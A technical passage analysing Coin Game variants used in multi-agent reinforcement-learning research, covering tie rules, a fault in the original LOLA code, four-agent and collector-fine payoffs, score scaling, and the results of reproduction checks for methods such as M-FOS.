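The two coins are also equally quick to reach about half of the time. Red then scores the same whichever it takes, but Blue loses 2 points if Red takes the blue one. Otherwise, the red coin is closer as often as the blue one. A purely selfish Red could therefore have an own-coin share anywhere between 25% and 75%, depending on how it chooses between equally close coins. If it also wants to keep Blue from taking red coins, its share will be nearer 75%. In a one-coin game between two similar agents, a share of 70% would suggest some restraint,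 but here Red might reach it without giving up any points.

The victim of a theft also loses less than the 3 points it loses in the per-coin model, because a new coin of the same colour appears immediately. It loses 2 points and whatever progress it had made towards the old coin.

### Ties and the fault in the LOLA code

On a small board, two agents often reach a coin at the same moment. If each is one or two steps away with equal probability, about half of contested coins end in a tie. Ties also tend to repeat, because a tie leaves both agents on the same square, equally far from the next coin. They will arrive together again unless one takes a detour.

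In most recent versions, when both agents reach a coin at the same time, both collect it. The tie counts as one own pickup and one mismatched pickup, which pulls the pooled own-coin share towards 50%. Zhao and colleagues report very similar results when they split tied coins evenly instead.

The rule in the original LOLA code was very different. The paper describes a game in which both agents collect a tied coin, but Zhao and colleagues found that the code always gave it to Red. The per-coin model shows how much this could matter. If Red wins a share *w* of the contested coins, two greedy agents average

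Red: 2*w* − 1, Blue: 1 − 2*w*.

If half of the contests are ties and the agents split the others evenly, *w* is 3/4. Under mutual greed, Red then averages 0.5 points per coin, the same as under mutual restraint, while Blue averages −0.5. Red gains nothing by agreeing to mutual restraint, and Blue cannot deter Red by threatening to become greedy. If repeated ties push *w* above 3/4, Red prefers mutual greed to mutual restraint. With this fault, the game may no longer be a social dilemma for Red.

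Zhao and colleagues say that faults like this one make the original results irreproducible. The published figures came from a game that differs from the one the paper describes, so a researcher can match the code or the description but not both. But the fault does not show that LOLA's 80% own-coin share was spurious. Ties occur only when both agents go for the same coin, so they matter less once agents have learned some restraint, and nobody has established whether the fault helped or hindered that learning.

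Zhao and colleagues' LOLA runs do not settle the matter either, because their set-up differed in other ways too. They did try seven other values for the learning rate that LOLA assumes for its partner, to check whether one badly chosen setting had caused LOLA's failure, and got similar results.

Ties, in which both agents reach a coin at once, also reveal information. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* attributes The Good Shepherd's success without memory to one such clue, the sight of both agents and a coin on the same square. But a replacement coin lands on that square after only one tie in nine, so this is probably not the full explanation. Two agents on a square without a coin are a weaker but more common sign that both have just gone for the same coin.

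*JaxMARL* includes the Coin Game but leaves it out of the minimum set of games it recommends for testing agents with mixed motives. It instead recommends two games from the STORM family, citing the problems that the SHAPER paper found. Agents in STORM games gather tokens, and SHAPER also played games of this kind. They see only part of an eight-by-eight board and cannot share a square, so they have to remember more of what their partners did.

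### Four agents

The game has also been extended to four agents and four colours, as in the experiments of Altmann and colleagues. Suppose that only the owner of a stolen coin pays the penalty, and that all agents who go for a coin have an equal chance of getting it. A greedy agent among three other greedy agents collects a quarter of all coins. A quarter of the coins are its own colour, and the others take three quarters of those. Its average per coin is therefore

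1/4 − 2 × (1/4 × 3/4) = −1/8.

When all agents are greedy, each gets zero in the two-agent model, but in this four-agent game each loses points and would be better off if nobody collected anything. If every agent except the thief lost points for a theft, instead of only the coin's owner, the average would be −7/8. A description of a four-agent game therefore has to specify who loses points when a coin is stolen.

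With only the owner paying, the averages per coin are:

| | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, all others selective | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| All selective | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All greedy | 0 | −0.125 |
| Selective, all others greedy | −0.25 | −0.3125 |

In the two-agent model, an agent gains 0.25 by turning greedy, whatever the other agent does. With four agents, greed is still the better choice, but the gain is 0.375 if the others are selective and only about 0.19 if they are greedy, because more agents then compete for each coin.

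Retaliation is also less precise. If Red responds to a theft by taking every coin, it hurts both the thief and the two agents that did nothing. To punish only the thief, Red has to remember who stole from it and recognise that agent's coins.

### Versions that fine the collector

In the version that DeRieux and Saad used for their quantum agents, the collector of a mismatched coin loses 2 points and the owner loses nothing. This gives the following averages in the per-coin model:

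| | Usual penalty | Collector loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy against selective | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both selective | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both greedy | 0 | −0.25 |
| Selective against greedy | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Turning greedy now lowers an agent's reward by 0.5, whatever its partner does. This removes both motives that define a social dilemma, because an agent gets less reward from exploiting a selective partner than from mutual restraint, and more from staying selective against a greedy partner than from being greedy too. Selfish agents can therefore learn restraint without memory, threats or concern for their partner.

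A smaller fine would also work. If the collector keeps its point, any fine above 1 point makes theft unprofitable.

DeRieux and Saad report that their method reached a "cooperative strategy" up to 17.8% faster than the alternatives. The result concerns how quickly agents learn which coins to collect and how well they divide the work. It can't be compared with the results for LOLA or POLA, whose agents have to give up points they could have taken.

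A different game from 2018, also called the Coin Game, gives both agents a shared reward. Its agents may find it hard to coordinate, but neither can gain at the other's expense.

### Comparing scores between versions

Even when two versions have the same payoffs, their scores have different scales. A selective agent with a selective partner scores approximately:

| Version | Points per step |
|---|---|
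| 2017 tournament | at most 0.05 |
| One coin, 3×3 board, alternating colours | 0.33 |
| One coin of each colour, 3×3 board | 0.69 |

A score of 0.3 points per step is therefore close to perfect in the second version and less than half of the maximum in the third. Lee and colleagues divide total points by 15 because the last of the 16 steps in their games only resets the board and gives no reward. Dividing by 16 would make every score about 6% lower.

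The SHAPER paper reports points per game. If its games also lasted 16 steps, two selective agents could have earned at most about 21 points between them. The most cooperative pair in its comparison, a naive learner and M-FOS trained by evolution strategies, earned 5.4 points, about a quarter of that maximum. SHAPER and its partner earned 1.3.

A known ending also matters more in short games. An agent that keeps track of time can safely steal in the last few steps, which make up a much larger share of a 16-step game than of a 500-step one.

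### The 2026 reproduction checks

Results may also fail to carry over for reasons other than differences in the rules. Before their tournament, Lee and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce earlier Coin Game results. For M-FOS, they used the original code and the original game with four moves. To pass the test, at least two of three training runs had to reach about three quarters of the published scores.

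| Check | Published | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS against a naive learner | 44.26 | at least 33.2 | 70.89 |
| The naive learner's score | −24.62 | at most −18.5 | −75.00 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | 20.56 | at least 15.4 | 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42 |

The reproduction supported the original finding that M-FOS can exploit a naive learner, but not the finding that it improves the joint outcome. M-FOS passed the test against a naive learner in two of three runs, and Lee and colleagues flagged it as stronger than published, though it was stronger only at exploiting its partner. The two agents' joint score fell from almost 20 points in the published result to about −4.

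The self-play result failed its check because only one of the three runs reached 15.4. That run scored above the published figure, and the three runs averaged 15.2, so the training schedule can produce some cooperation, but not reliably.

Lee and colleagues then trained M-FOS in their own version of the game, which also lets agents stand still. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored even higher, with 113.55, 105.21 and 75.94. In self-play, the three runs scored 29.95, 25.98 and −3.48. The average they compared with DUOS, 0.073 points per step, combines two partly cooperative runs with one in which the agents lost points.

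The checks on the other methods were less informative. SHAPER had no published target in this format, so Lee and colleagues could confirm only that all three training runs finished. The Reciprocator's check was inconclusive. They tested LOQA and Advantage Alignment only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one of six LOQA runs and none of six Advantage Alignment runs succeeded. These failures are a reason for caution about both methods, but they don't show whether the published Coin Game results can be reproduced.

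More runs would help with most of these problems, and simulation is now fast enough to allow them. *JaxMARL*'s implementation simulates 40 million steps per second when it runs 10,000 games in parallel with agents that move at random, compared with 20,000 steps per second for an older implementation running a single game. Training takes much longer than simulation alone, but researchers who use simple learners could now test them on several versions of the game, with many runs on each.
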